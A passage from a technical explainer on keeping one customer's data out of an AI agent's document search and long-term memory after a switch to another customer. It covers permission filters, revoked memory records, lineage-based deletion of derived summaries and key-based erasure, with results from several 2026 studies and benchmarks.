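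This result does not contradict Namboothiri's, in which filtering after the search performed badly, because the two experiments measured different points in the process. Namboothiri's 86.1% counts forbidden passages among the candidates before the filter removes any, while Xu and colleagues counted the passages that the search returned after filtering. One system could have a high rate on the first measure and zero on the second. Running a filter later also doesn't make it more current, because a late filter that consulted an old copy of the permissions would let Alder's passages through as well.

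The delay inside the index was short. On a full Milvus server, Xu and colleagues withdrew 200 passages under each of several consistency settings. With the two looser settings, the typical delay was about 0.3 seconds, and 95% of withdrawals took effect within 0.43 seconds. With the two stricter settings, no completed search returned a withdrawn passage. The researchers ran this test once, on a single machine with 200 passages, so a large system spread over many servers could be slower.

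An agent that searches twice a second would make about one search in that time. For most operators, the schedule for copying permissions is therefore a much bigger problem than the database. Budigi and Sirigiri's design removes the gap inside the database by updating documents, vectors and permissions in a single step, but it can't remove the 17-hour wait in the invented case, because Alder sets its permissions in another system. Alder should ask the operator how long a permission change in its own folder takes to reach the search results, not just how long the database takes to apply it.

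An operator can filter both during the search and after it. Filtering during the search provides enough results, and a second check against the current permission record catches passages whose labels are out of date. Arceo and Narsing's software always filters after the search, even when the database has already filtered during it.

The second check should come before the software opens the passages' text. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes that the software first obtain only the candidates' identifiers, then decide which ones the reader may see, and only then fetch the text. It also warns that a ranking based on forbidden content can itself reveal information. For example, if the agent in the example received four Birch passages ranked 2, 5, 6 and 9, it could infer that someone else's contracts matched the question better than Birch's best passage.

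Some systems follow links from the passages they find to related records. A Birch contract may link to a supplier's record, which links to Alder's contract with the same supplier. Checking permission only on the original search results would not cover Alder's contract, so *Retrieval Pivot*, a defence described in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), checks permission at every link.

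### What remains when the filter works

A filter controls new searches, but the agent may still have passages from earlier ones. Arceo and Narsing warn that a long conversation can accumulate passages that nobody checks again. If the hypothetical agent continues Friday's session on Monday, Alder's contracts may still be in its prompt, and it can quote them without searching. *Privacy Conductor* leaves this problem out of scope, since its design governs what the system delivers to the model, not what the model later writes. The operator should start a new session for Birch and store each customer's conversations separately.

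Saved answers cause a similar problem. The software may keep the answer to a common question and reuse it to save time and money. If it identifies saved answers only by the wording of the question, Birch could receive an answer based on Alder's contracts without the filter ever running. The software therefore needs to record which customer each saved answer belongs to, and the operator has to discard Alder's answers when the contract ends. Passages copied into working files, and notes the agent wrote from them, need separate treatment.

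The vectors are also a kind of copy, because an attacker who obtains them can train a program to reconstruct some of the original text. Liu and colleagues' survey describes an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2025) in which the reconstructions scored 83 for overlap with the original wording, on a scale that normally runs to 100. A form of encryption that still allowed similarity searches reduced the score to 12. An agent that can only send queries never sees the vectors, so the danger comes from people who can reach the database itself, including the operator's staff and anyone who steals a backup. If the embeddings remain, the operator should not tell Alder that its contracts are gone.

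Deleting a passage may not remove its vector either. In an HNSW graph, searches may pass through one vector to reach others, so many databases keep the vector, mark it as deleted and stop returning it. According to the survey, Chakraborttii and colleagues (2026) found that text can be recovered from these vectors until someone rebuilds the index. Their reconstructions scored 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they recovered only part of the wording. The score on clinical notes was 0.009, which the survey attributes to the reconstruction program handling medical language badly. A better program might recover more, so the low score is little reassurance about Alder's contracts.

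Xu and colleagues add that backups and exported copies can still contain a vector after the operator has removed it from the live index. They recommend keeping a list of withdrawn items for as long as any such copy exists and applying it whenever someone restores or rebuilds the index. Without that list, an operator who restores last month's backup could make Alder's contracts searchable again.

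## Stored memory: marking, hiding and deleting records

When the hypothetical accounts agent starts work for Birch, it still has notes from Alder in its memory, such as which supplier tolerates late payment. A filter on document search won't cover those notes if the software keeps them in a separate store. The operator can mark the notes as no longer valid, stop the software from returning them, or delete them.

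### How a memory system writes, updates and returns a record

Many memory systems handle records in three steps:

1. After a conversation or task, a language model picks out facts worth keeping, and the software stores each one, usually with a date.
2. When new information arrives, the software looks for existing records on the same subject. It may add a record, rewrite an old one, mark it as out of date or delete it.
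3. When the agent starts a related task, the software finds the closest records and puts their text into the prompt.

Retrieval often leaves a record's dates and status marks in the database, so a model that receives two contradictory records may have no way to identify the current one.

Other systems keep memory in ordinary files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide to the company's hosted agents, describes stores of text documents that an agent reads and edits with its file tools. A developer can keep a separate store for each user, team or project. The software attaches stores only when it creates a session, and nobody can remove one during the session. If the invented operator used this product, it would have to start a new session for Birch without Alder's store.

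Researchers have paid much less attention to how agents forget memories than to how they retrieve them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting records and found that 269 dealt with retrieval, 66 with forgetting and 27 with undoing the effects of a bad record.

### Three treatments of an old record

| Treatment | What the software does | Main reason | What remains |
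|---|---|---|---|
| Marked invalid but kept | Adds a status or an end date to the record | To explain past decisions | The full text, which a search may still return |
| Withheld when read | Leaves the record out of the results | To keep it from the agent while auditors can still read it | The full text, in the store |
| Deleted | Removes the record | To end all further use, for example at a customer's request | Possibly backups, earlier versions and copies |

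An auditor may need to know what the agent's memory recorded as true on a past date. Suppose Alder lets one manager approve large payments until 1 June, then requires two. The new rule reaches the agent's memory on 10 June. On 5 June, the agent makes a large payment with one manager's approval.

To explain that payment, the store needs two kinds of dates: when each rule applied at Alder, and when the agent's memory treated it as current. The agent believed a rule on a given day if

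*date stored ≤ that day < date marked invalid*

The agent had stored the old rule months earlier and did not mark it invalid until 10 June, so it still treated the rule as valid on 5 June. The payment broke Alder's policy because the update arrived late. If the software had overwritten the old rule, the auditor might have concluded that the agent ignored an instruction.

Old records can also be useful in everyday work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, give the example of a user who moves from Sydney to San Francisco. The Sydney address should no longer affect restaurant suggestions, but it is still the right answer when the user asks where they used to live. Their system gives each record one of four states (active, needs verification, historical only or superseded) and adjusts the record's search score based on that state. For a question about the present, an active record gains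 0.12 and a superseded one loses 0.22.

Giving a superseded record a lower score does not guarantee that the software will leave it out. The record can still reach the prompt if it matches the question closely or if few other records match. That may be acceptable for an old address, but a record that the agent no longer has permission to use should be excluded however well it matches.

Product terms can hide the difference between withholding a record and deleting it. In *Supersession, decay, and forget*, a guide from the database vendor SurrealDB, "forget" is soft by default, so matching records no longer appear in current searches. Some systems instead gradually lower the rank of unused memories. Ding and colleagues point out that lowering a record's rank does not satisfy a deletion request, because the right question can still retrieve it.

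Anthropic's *Memory Stores* lists archiving and deletion as separate operations. After deletion, a store and all its memories and versions are "no longer retrievable", which doesn't rule out copies on backup disks. Every edit to a note creates a new version and leaves the earlier ones unaltered. If the operator removes Alder's prices from a note, the earlier version still contains them. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can redact content from that history.

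### Agents that followed revoked policies

*Revoked but Still Authoritative*, published in September 2026, tested whether marking a record invalid keeps agents from acting on it. The researchers examined five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep (which uses Graphiti's engine), mem0, langmem and cognee. They wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked policy that allowed a harmful action and a replacement that prohibited it. In one, the revoked policy allowed a company to send personal data to outside vendors.

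The researchers put both policies into the store, asked an ordinary question and passed the results to a model, which chose between a safe and an unsafe action. They ran nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, ten times on each scenario, for 810 trials per set-up. Where a product allowed it, they entered the old policy already marked as revoked. In other runs, they supplied plain text and left the memory system to detect the change.

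Revocation failed in three ways:

| Failure | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| The system never recorded the revocation | cognee, langmem and mem0, in all nine scenarios, when they received plain text |
| The system recorded it but did not show the mark to the application | Zep, which marked the old policy in six of the nine scenarios |
| The system recorded it and showed the mark, but still returned the policy | Graphiti by default, and mem0 after the researchers switched off its expiry filter |

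With its default settings, mem0 withheld a policy that the researchers had marked as expired, so the paper's abstract is too strong in stating that no system enforces revocation by default. mem0 failed at an earlier step, when it did not detect from plain text that the policy had changed.

The researchers measured the full effect on Graphiti and on mem0 without its filter, where they had verified that the mark was in place. Both returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. The researchers attribute the ranking to the wording of the old policies, which tended to be more absolute. Since they wrote the scenarios, real policies may not show the same pattern.

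| Defence | Trials with an unsafe action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 699 of 1,620 | 43.1% |
| Warning in the prompt to disregard superseded facts | 603 of 1,620 | 37.2% |
| Filter on the agent's chosen action | 293 of 1,620 | 18.1% |
| Filter at the store | 0 of 1,620 | 0% |

The warning had little effect because nothing in the prompt identified the superseded policy. The filter on the agent's action worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real company's filter might not have. Only the filter at the store kept the old policy out of the prompt.

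The 43.1% average depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when their instructions contained no rule against it, and in 12.9% when the instructions included one. The two groups of trials also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adding a rule. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the most capable models weren't clearly safer.

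A comparison within mem0 gives the clearest evidence of the cause. The researchers ran it twice on identical data, changing only whether searches returned expired records. Testing nine models on nine scenarios gave 81 matched pairs of results. In 39 pairs, unsafe actions appeared only when searches returned expired records. In the other 42, there were none under either setting. Customers should therefore find out how a product's search is configured as well as whether it marks old records.

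### The guard and its errors

The researchers also built a guard, a program that checks records as they pass from the store to the agent. It first withholds any record that the store has marked as revoked. It then compares the remaining records in pairs, looking for two that share many words but contain opposing terms, different quantities or a different number of negations. If the dates show which record is older, the guard withholds the older one. Otherwise, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

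An earlier version inferred the age of records from the order of the search results. When a store supplied no dates, this version withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe-action rate from 0% to 100%. The current version therefore requires evidence of age before it withholds either record.

Where stores showed the revocation mark, the guard prevented every unsafe action. That was expected, because it reads the same mark as the store's own filter. The results with plain text are more informative, since most systems had recorded no mark:

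- On mem0, the guard allowed no unsafe actions. The store filter allowed 5 in 810 trials with mem0's default setting and 24 with the expiry filter off.
- On Zep, unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. Zep divides one policy into several records and revokes only some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked records.
- On cognee, unsafe actions rose slightly, from 44 to 53, and on Graphiti from 81 to 83.

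The guard can also hide information the agent needs. With mem0's expiry filter off, it wrongly withheld 6 of 24 current records. The guard is a useful backup for a store with poor records, but marking records reliably is much better.

### Decisions that agents write back to memory

Even the store filter was no longer fully effective once agents could record their own decisions. In a test on Graphiti, an agent acted on the revoked policy, and the researchers saved its decision as a new record. They then gave another agent a related task with the filter on. This agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of 356 runs, and the rate reached 83.1% by the third such task. The filter had removed the revoked policy but not the decision based on it, which was a current record with no mark.

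The effect was much smaller when Graphiti's ordinary process handled the decision, because it kept an active record in only 22 of 358 runs. With that process, the rate of unsafe actions on the later tasks ranged from 7.5% to 12.8%. The larger effect applies to systems that deliberately save every decision. Summaries and other derived records can carry old information past a filter in the same way.

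A second agent is not an independent check if it reads the same store. In another test, one agent made a decision and a reviewing agent asked its own question about the policy. Without a filter, the reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose it. When the researchers filtered every agent's reads, no agent chose the unsafe action. In the invented case, the operator would have to filter both the accounts agent's reads and the sub-agent's.

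In a test with decoy tools, filtering the memory store reduced dangerous tool use, but refusing dangerous shell commands did not. Agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs with no defence, 62 with the command rule, and 8 with the store filter.

### Accurate notes about the wrong customer

The study did not test a move between customers, and unlike its revoked policies, most of Alder's notes are still true. Alder's supplier still accepts late payment, for example, and nothing the agent learns at Birch contradicts that. A system that marks records only when it finds a contradiction would still treat all of these notes as current.

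The guard could even withhold the wrong customer's rule. Suppose Birch supplied a rule in September that one manager may approve payments, and Alder changed its own rule in October to require two. If the agent moves from Alder to Birch in November with both rules in memory, the guard may treat them as conflicting versions of one rule and withhold Birch's because it is older. The operator therefore has to record the change of customer, either by marking all of Alder's notes or by labelling every note with its owner and checking the label at each search.

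*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out such a check. A record is usable only if

*it is relevant **and** has the right owner **and** policy permits its use **and** it fits the time in question*

Each of the four conditions can be answered yes, no or unresolved. A record is approved only if all four answers are yes, and a single no rules it out. When the agent works for Birch, Alder's note about late payment is relevant and current, but it is ruled out because it belongs to Alder. If the note has no owner label, its status is unresolved, and withholding it is safer after a change of customer.

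The researchers tested owner labels on 3,767 questions from two public benchmarks of long-term memory. When they searched everyone's records, an average of 8.4% of the results they assessed belonged to someone else. Limiting the search to the right owner's records reduced this to zero, although that result depends on correct labels, as in the document-search tests. The restriction also raised the share of required records among the top 20 results from 43.2% to 53.3%.

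Language models were poor substitutes for labels. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash to judge from the text alone which records were off limits in 72 cases, and allowed them to reject at most 1% of the required records. GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations under that limit, and Gemini could not meet it. Of these results, this one is the closest to the move from Alder to Birch, although the benchmarks don't include a change of customer.

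### Leaving the check to the agent

An operator might give the agent old notes with links to their sources and expect it to check them. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested this with agents that inherited six one-line notes and could look up the sources of two. One note prohibited reusing a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. A lookup would have revealed the change.

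In the main experiment, six models looked up that note in 20.1% of runs. When the prohibition was out of date, they followed it in 116 of 150 runs, but they acted on the newer record in all 32 runs where their own lookups reached it. When the researcher used one of the two lookups on that note for them, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with the current record.

The cap of two lookups was important. In a later experiment, agents that could look up four of the six sources checked the prohibition in 88.7% of runs. With two lookups, a one-sentence instruction to prefer notes that state a limit also corrected most decisions, though such a note was decisive in this scenario.

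Agents followed both the outdated note in this study, which was too strict, and the revoked policies in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, which were too permissive. When a successor inherits the accounts agent's notes, software should check that each note is still valid every time it returns one, since an agent with hundreds of notes can't look up every source.

### Several people sharing one memory

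*GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for assistants that serve many people from one shared memory. Its 91 simulated episodes are set in hospitals, offices, schools and households. Episodes average 223 turns and 13 people, who add facts, change permissions and ask the assistant to forget things. At each of 2,218 checkpoints, a question tests whether the assistant gives an authorised person a complete answer, protects information from an unauthorised one, or keeps a deleted fact out of its answer. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample.

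The benchmark combines the results into one score:

*score = usefulness × (1 − access violations) × (1 − forgetting failures)*

Multiplying the three parts prevents an assistant from scoring well by refusing everything or by telling everyone everything. The best result came from GPT-5.4 on the medical episodes, with the history of each episode in its prompt. It answered 91.4% of authorised questions correctly, violated access rules at 10.4% of the relevant checkpoints and failed to forget at 2.3%:

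*0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977 ≈ 0.80*

The same set-up was almost as useful in the office episodes, at 89.6%, but access violations reached 33.9%:

*0.896 × 0.661 × 0.955 ≈ 0.57*

Access accounts for most of the difference. If violations had occurred at the medical rate, the office score would have been about 0.77. Office requests are hard to judge because many sound reasonable, such as when a colleague on a neighbouring project claims to be asking on a manager's behalf.

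| GPT-5.4 set-up | Episodes | Usefulness | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | Medical | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| History in the prompt | Office | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Search that uses access rules | Medical | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
| Search that uses access rules | Office | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
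| mem0 | Medical | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| mem0 | Office | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8% |

In GateMem, search that took account of access rules reduced violations in the office episodes to 19.9%, but in the medical episodes it made the assistant much less useful and no safer. The perfect results for filters elsewhere are consistent with this, because a filter on owner labels starts with the correct answer, while the software in GateMem has to work out who may know what as permissions change through conversation.

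GateMem did not test a change of customer either. Everyone in an episode belongs to the same hospital, office, school or household, and the assistant serves them all throughout. Separating Alder from Birch should be easier, because the operator can withhold all of Alder's notes at once instead of judging each fact for each person. But if those notes stay in the prompt, the model has to keep them from everyone at Birch. The 33.9% comes from questions designed to expose leaks, so it doesn't measure how often leaks happen in everyday use, but it is still far too high for an operator to rely on the model to withhold the notes.

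### Forgetting in answers and deletion from storage

GateMem measures *behavioural forgetting*, or whether an assistant keeps a deleted fact out of its answers. An assistant fails if it reveals the fact, reconstructs it or confirms someone's guess about it. As Ren and colleagues state, the test does not measure *physical deletion*, the removal of the data from wherever the system stores it.

The difference is clearest in GPT-5.4's medical result. The set-up with only 2.3% forgetting failures deleted nothing. It kept up to 300 of the most recent turns in the prompt, so in a typical episode the model could read both the fact and the request to forget it, but usually did not repeat the fact.

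That kind of forgetting depends on the model. Given the same office histories, GPT-5.4 failed to forget at 4.5% of the relevant checkpoints, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a much smaller model, failed at 64.9%. If an operator has only told the agent to forget Alder, a switch to a cheaper model could bring the information back without anyone changing a record.

Physically deleting a note doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop using its contents, since copies may survive. Alder therefore needs separate evidence that the note is gone and that the agent no longer uses what it said. Questioning the agent can reveal a failure to forget, but even a long series of good answers can't show that the notes have been deleted. Someone has to check that by inspecting the store, its earlier versions and its backups.

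## Summaries, facts and skills derived from old records

Deleting a note from an agent's memory does not delete what the agent wrote after reading it. In a test for *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), a model wrote 967 memories of its own from 2,795 conversation turns. In the invented example of an accounts agent leaving Alder, the operator has to deal with both Alder's records and everything the agent derived from them.

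### One record and its descendants

Suppose Alder's finance director emails the agent in March about a late payment. Over the following weeks, the agent's software produces four more items from that email.

| Item | Text | What was in the prompt when the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | "Cash is tight until June. Our packaging supplier will take payment 20 days late if we phone first." | – |
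| Extracted fact | "The packaging supplier accepts payment 20 days late after a phone call." | The email and nine other messages |
| Session summary | "Reviewed March payments and delayed two because of Alder's cash position." | All of that day's messages |
| Profile entry | "Alder runs short of cash in spring." | Three session summaries |
| Skill | "When a customer is short of cash, pay packaging suppliers last and phone them first." | The fact, the profile entry and two payment records |

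A search for the email's wording would find the extracted fact but could easily miss the profile entry, which shares few words with the email. A search for Alder's name would miss the skill. Each item also has its own embedding, and someone with access to the database may be able to recover text from it.

The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a profile claim may stay active after someone deletes the conversation that supported it. According to the survey, it is still an open question how reliably memory systems extend the deletion to such claims.

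### Lineage

The *lineage* of a derived item is the record of which earlier items it was made from. Those items are its parents, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. An operator who wants to remove a set of records *R* completely has to deal with what Ameur and colleagues call its lineage closure:

*closure(R) = R and every item that has an ancestor in R*

The closure of the finance director's email contains all five items in the table, while the closure of the profile entry contains only that entry and the skill.

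An agent can draw on an old record indirectly, through later text derived from it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that receives only the last five messages. The user's first message mentions living in Paris. By the eighth message, the prompt no longer contains the first, but it still contains an earlier reply based on that message, so the chatbot's new reply reveals the location.

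The software has to note which records an item was derived from when it writes the item, because it may be impossible to identify them from the text later. According to Ding and colleagues, the public documentation of deployed assistants describes ways to view, edit and switch off memories but rarely mentions a way to see where a derived memory came from.

### Which records count as parents

The software can choose an item's parents in two main ways. It can list everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote the item, which Ameur and colleagues call the *sound* rule. Their *attributed* rule is to list only the most likely sources, such as the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to the new text.

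The sound rule works because a model's output depends only on its prompt, its weights and chance. Under the rule, if an item is outside the closure of the finance director's email, the prompt that produced it contained neither the email nor anything derived from it. The email therefore could not have influenced the item, however the model works inside. Applying this argument to each item in the order the model wrote them extends it to the whole memory.

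The attributed rule has no such argument to support it, because a model can take a detail from a source that the software did not select. Most of the source messages for the hypothetical session summary concern ordinary invoices, and the three closest to the summary might all be about invoices. The operator would then delete the email but keep a summary that mentions Alder's cash position. Ameur and colleagues saw this in tests where the model included a planted secret in a summary and the attribution method missed its source.

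The sound rule does not cover what the weights already contain, copies that left the system before the deletion, or the same information arriving from another source. If the finance director also mentioned the cash shortage in a separate message, deleting the email would leave that message and its descendants. The rule also works only if the software has access to the whole prompt. A tool that reads memory by another route would leave gaps in the record.

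The rule's other disadvantage is that it removes items that may have taken nothing from the deleted record. Ohrimenko uses the same strict definition but suggests relaxing it for some applications, for example by removing only items derived directly from the deleted record or by estimating which sources had the most influence. Either approach may be reasonable for an outdated restaurant preference, but with a departing customer's confidential records, the operator would be guessing which remaining items contain nothing from them.

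### What survives when someone deletes a record

Many memory systems change nothing in the store when asked to forget, so they fail whether or not they track lineage. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 50 simulated long conversations with 135 requests to forget. They also ran a copy of each conversation without the requests, so that a system would not get credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

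To pass a request, a system had to withhold the information even under trick questions, keep three unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar ones. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The standard is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole request, but the systems also did badly on direct questions about the facts they had been asked to forget. The best memory system got 40.6% of those questions right. Several systems stored the request like any other message and had no way to act on it. LangMem, which could delete facts, sometimes deleted ones nobody had asked it to, including a user's street address.

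*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested what remains after a record is successfully deleted. The researchers ran each case twice. In one run, the agent's memory received a made-up secret, the software wrote a summary, and the researchers deleted the original record. In the other, a neutral message replaced the secret, so the agent could answer correctly only by guessing.

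After the deletion, a single direct question recovered the secret in 68% of 200 cases with familiar kinds of data and in 64% of 200 cases with unfamiliar kinds. Runs without the secret produced no correct answers. The summary joined the original records word for word, so by design it kept a complete copy of the secret. The result confirms that deleting a record is not enough, but it doesn't show how often ordinary summaries keep secrets.

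In a second test, the researchers removed the complete copy. The secret was a three-part code, and memory held the parts in separate records along with a public rule for combining them. Three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3) reconstructed the exact code in 62–99% of cases. When the researchers left out one part, no model recovered the full code, but the models still disclosed the other two parts in most cases. Removing everything derived from the deleted record brought recovery to zero in both tests. This was to be expected because the benchmark tracked the full lineage of every item.

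Saleh and colleagues also found that a scoring error can look like successful forgetting. With one answer format, Mistral and Phi-3 officially scored zero because the scoring program checked the wrong field, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively. An operator who tests an agent after a deletion should also read the raw replies.

Deletion tools in consumer chatbots can also leave information behind. Ohrimenko removed a fact from Copilot's list of saved memories and asked it to forget the information. Copilot agreed, but later referred to the fact again because it was still in the chat history. ChatGPT also repeated a fact after a request to forget it. Gemini let users delete individual prompts, but replies based on them remained. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often deletion fails.

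Ohrimenko then built DeLLM, a program that gives the model at most five relevant earlier messages and records them as the parents of its reply. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM also deletes its descendants. In a test with 100 made-up people, two small OpenAI models with ordinary memory still answered 96% and 98.5% of questions about facts they had been told to remove. With DeLLM, both answered 2.5%, close to the 1–2% for models with no memory, and still answered practically every question about the remaining facts.

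Searching for similar text was a poor substitute for tracking lineage. Ohrimenko tried deleting every message whose similarity to the fact to be forgotten exceeded a threshold. Removing as much of that information as DeLLM did required a very low threshold, which reduced accuracy on the facts that should have remained from 100% to 25.8%.

### Secrets that other records imply

Even a complete lineage record cannot identify independent records that together reveal the same fact. Suppose the agent's memory also shows that Alder moved its payroll date, cancelled an order for new vans and asked its bank for a meeting. None of these records was derived from the finance director's email, but together they suggest that Alder is short of cash.

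Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, built a benchmark around this problem. They wrote 456 secrets into 15 long simulated conversations, with about eight pieces of indirect evidence for each secret. No single piece gave the secret away, but there were on average about 16 minimal combinations that did. Forgetting a secret therefore requires a deletion that

*removes every message stating the secret **and** at least one piece from every sufficient combination.*

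Three well-chosen deletions were enough for the average secret, and no secret needed more than five. The difficulty is finding them.

The researchers tested five memory designs with four language models. They measured recovery once through the system's own search and once by giving the model all the surviving evidence.

| What the researchers deleted | Secrets recovered through the system's search | Secrets recovered from the surviving evidence |
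|---|---|---|
| Messages stating the secret, and everything derived from them | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| The same, plus ten more messages ranked by search | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| The same, plus ten more messages chosen by a language model | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The difference between the two measures matters when checking a deletion, because an agent may fail to answer a question even though the evidence is still stored. Its search may have missed the evidence, and a differently worded question could find it.

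The clean-up's main weakness was its search. It gave the language model 20 candidates from which to choose ten deletions, but those candidates contained only about half of a secret's evidence. In a smaller test, expanding the list to 60 candidates with the same number of deletions reduced recovery of secrets from the surviving evidence by 12.5–23.9 percentage points. Evidence that linked several people or companies was hardest to find. In one case, the secret was that a company had hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. The records that proved it shared names with the request but little of its wording.

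The percentages probably overstate everyday risk, because Zhang and colleagues gave each secret plenty of evidence and used multiple-choice questions. Handling a change of customer is also easier than forgetting one secret, because the operator can remove all of Alder's records, including the payroll change and the cancelled order. The remaining risk comes from evidence outside those records, such as the operator's own calendar or Birch's notes about a supplier both companies use.

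### Withdrawing everything first, then rebuilding

Some derived items are worth keeping in a corrected form. If the invented session summary also covered the operator's own staff training, the operator may want a new summary without Alder's part. *MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safe order of work:

1. Use the lineage record to find every descendant of the deleted records.
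2. Withdraw all of them from use at once, before repairing anything.
3. Decide for each item whether permitted material is sufficient to rebuild it.
4. Choose which of those items are worth the cost of rebuilding.
5. Rebuild parents before their children, using only permitted material and parents that have already been rebuilt.
6. Return an item to use only if it passes its checks and every rebuilt parent it relies on has passed too.

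The second step prevents the agent from using old material during repairs. When Zhao and colleagues skipped it, the work took about half as long, but every affected item remained usable in the meantime.

The fourth step is an optimisation problem. The software chooses the set of items with the largest total of

*value of the rebuilt item − λ × cost of rebuilding it*

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. It may not choose an item without also choosing the affected parents that item needs.

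Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems on two agent benchmarks, after simulated deletions, corrections and tool changes. The existing systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none, as it must when the lineage record is complete, because it withdraws every descendant.

After deletions, MemoRepair rebuilt and returned 22.4% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other, so most derived items stayed withdrawn. Attempting every possible repair would have returned only slightly more (24.6% and 5.5%) and taken over 50% more work. In the Alder case, the share returned would probably be smaller, since the operator is not allowed to use any of Alder's records to rebuild the items.

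The procedure depends heavily on a complete record of which items were derived from which. Zhao and colleagues deleted links from this record at random to see how many affected items the procedure would miss.

| Lineage links missing | Affected items still available |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

Losing even a few lineage links has a large effect because one missing link can hide an item and everything derived from it. An operator who starts recording lineage halfway through Alder's contract will be missing far more than 5% of the links, and should withdraw every item that could have drawn on Alder's records before recording began.

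### Making every descendant unreadable

Withdrawn items may still exist on disk and in backups. Linera, a system by Ameur and colleagues, encrypts every item so that destroying one key makes a record and everything derived from it unreadable, wherever the copies are.

The keys come from one master secret. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, derives two secrets from it, then two more from each of those, and so on, until there are enough to give every original record its own key.

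A small tree for four records, A, B, C and D, shows how deletion works. The master secret produces one secret for A and B and another for C and D, and each of these produces two keys. To forget A, the software keeps B's key and the secret for C and D, and destroys everything else. It can still compute the keys to C and D, but it can't compute A's key from what it has kept. Linera's real tree has 32 levels, so forgetting a record adds at most 32 small secrets to those the software must keep.

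Linera computes the key of a derived item from the keys of all its parents:

*key of a derived item = one-way mix of (every parent's key, the item's own secret)*

If the operator destroys the key to the finance director's email, nobody can compute the key to the extracted fact or the session summary. Without the summary's key, nobody can compute the key to the profile entry, and the skill becomes unreadable in turn. All of these items are unreadable even if the software never finds and deletes them. Because each item also has its own secret, the operator can erase a wrong fact without losing the email it came from.

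Destroying the key also makes the encrypted email and summary in last month's backup unreadable, even if nobody can edit the backup. This works only if the backup doesn't include an old copy of the master secret, so the operator has to store that secret separately, for example in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys.

To test the system, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 wrote memories from the conversations, processing either a whole session or four turns at a time. The researchers then deleted the messages containing the secrets and gave a simulated attacker every file and all current keys.

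| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, whole-session memories | Secrets recovered, four-turn memories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Separate key for each item | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
| Linera, likeliest sources as parents | 13 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| Linera, everything in the prompt as parents | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

The count includes partial leaks, such as a surviving memory that mentions a door code without giving the number. But in 60 of the 67 cases with separate keys and whole-session memories, the exact secret was readable in text the model had written. All 13 leaks under the likeliest-source rule revealed only the topic. That rule had no leaks with four-turn memories, which is encouraging but not a guarantee.

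Ameur and colleagues also tried mem0 as an ordinary user would. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, searched for the related memories and deleted every match. No active memory mentioned a secret afterwards, but all three secrets remained in the product's files, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories.

With Linera, an attacker can still see how many items were derived from a forgotten record, but not their contents. The tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Larger models may copy secrets more or less often, which would change the results for ordinary deletion but not the proof behind Linera.

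### The cost of mixing customers' records

The strict lineage rule can remove a great deal of useful memory. Suppose the operator deletes a random share *p* of all original records, and a particular memory was written from *f* of them. The memory survives only if all *f* survive. Each does so with probability 1 − *p*, so

*probability that the memory survives ≈ (1 − p)^f*

| Original records behind the memory | 1% of records deleted | 20% of records deleted |
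|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% survive | 41% survive |
| 100 | 37% survive | Almost none (about 1 in 5 billion) |

The 20% column could represent an operator that kept several customers' records in one memory store, with a fifth of the records belonging to Alder. Real records would not be spread as evenly as the calculation assumes. An agent usually works on one customer's affairs for a while, so four consecutive messages are likely to concern the same customer. If every memory drew on only one customer's records and each customer's records produced a similar number of memories, Alder's departure would remove only the memories drawn from its own records, and about 80% would survive. The calculation therefore only illustrates how much can be lost when memories combine different customers' records.

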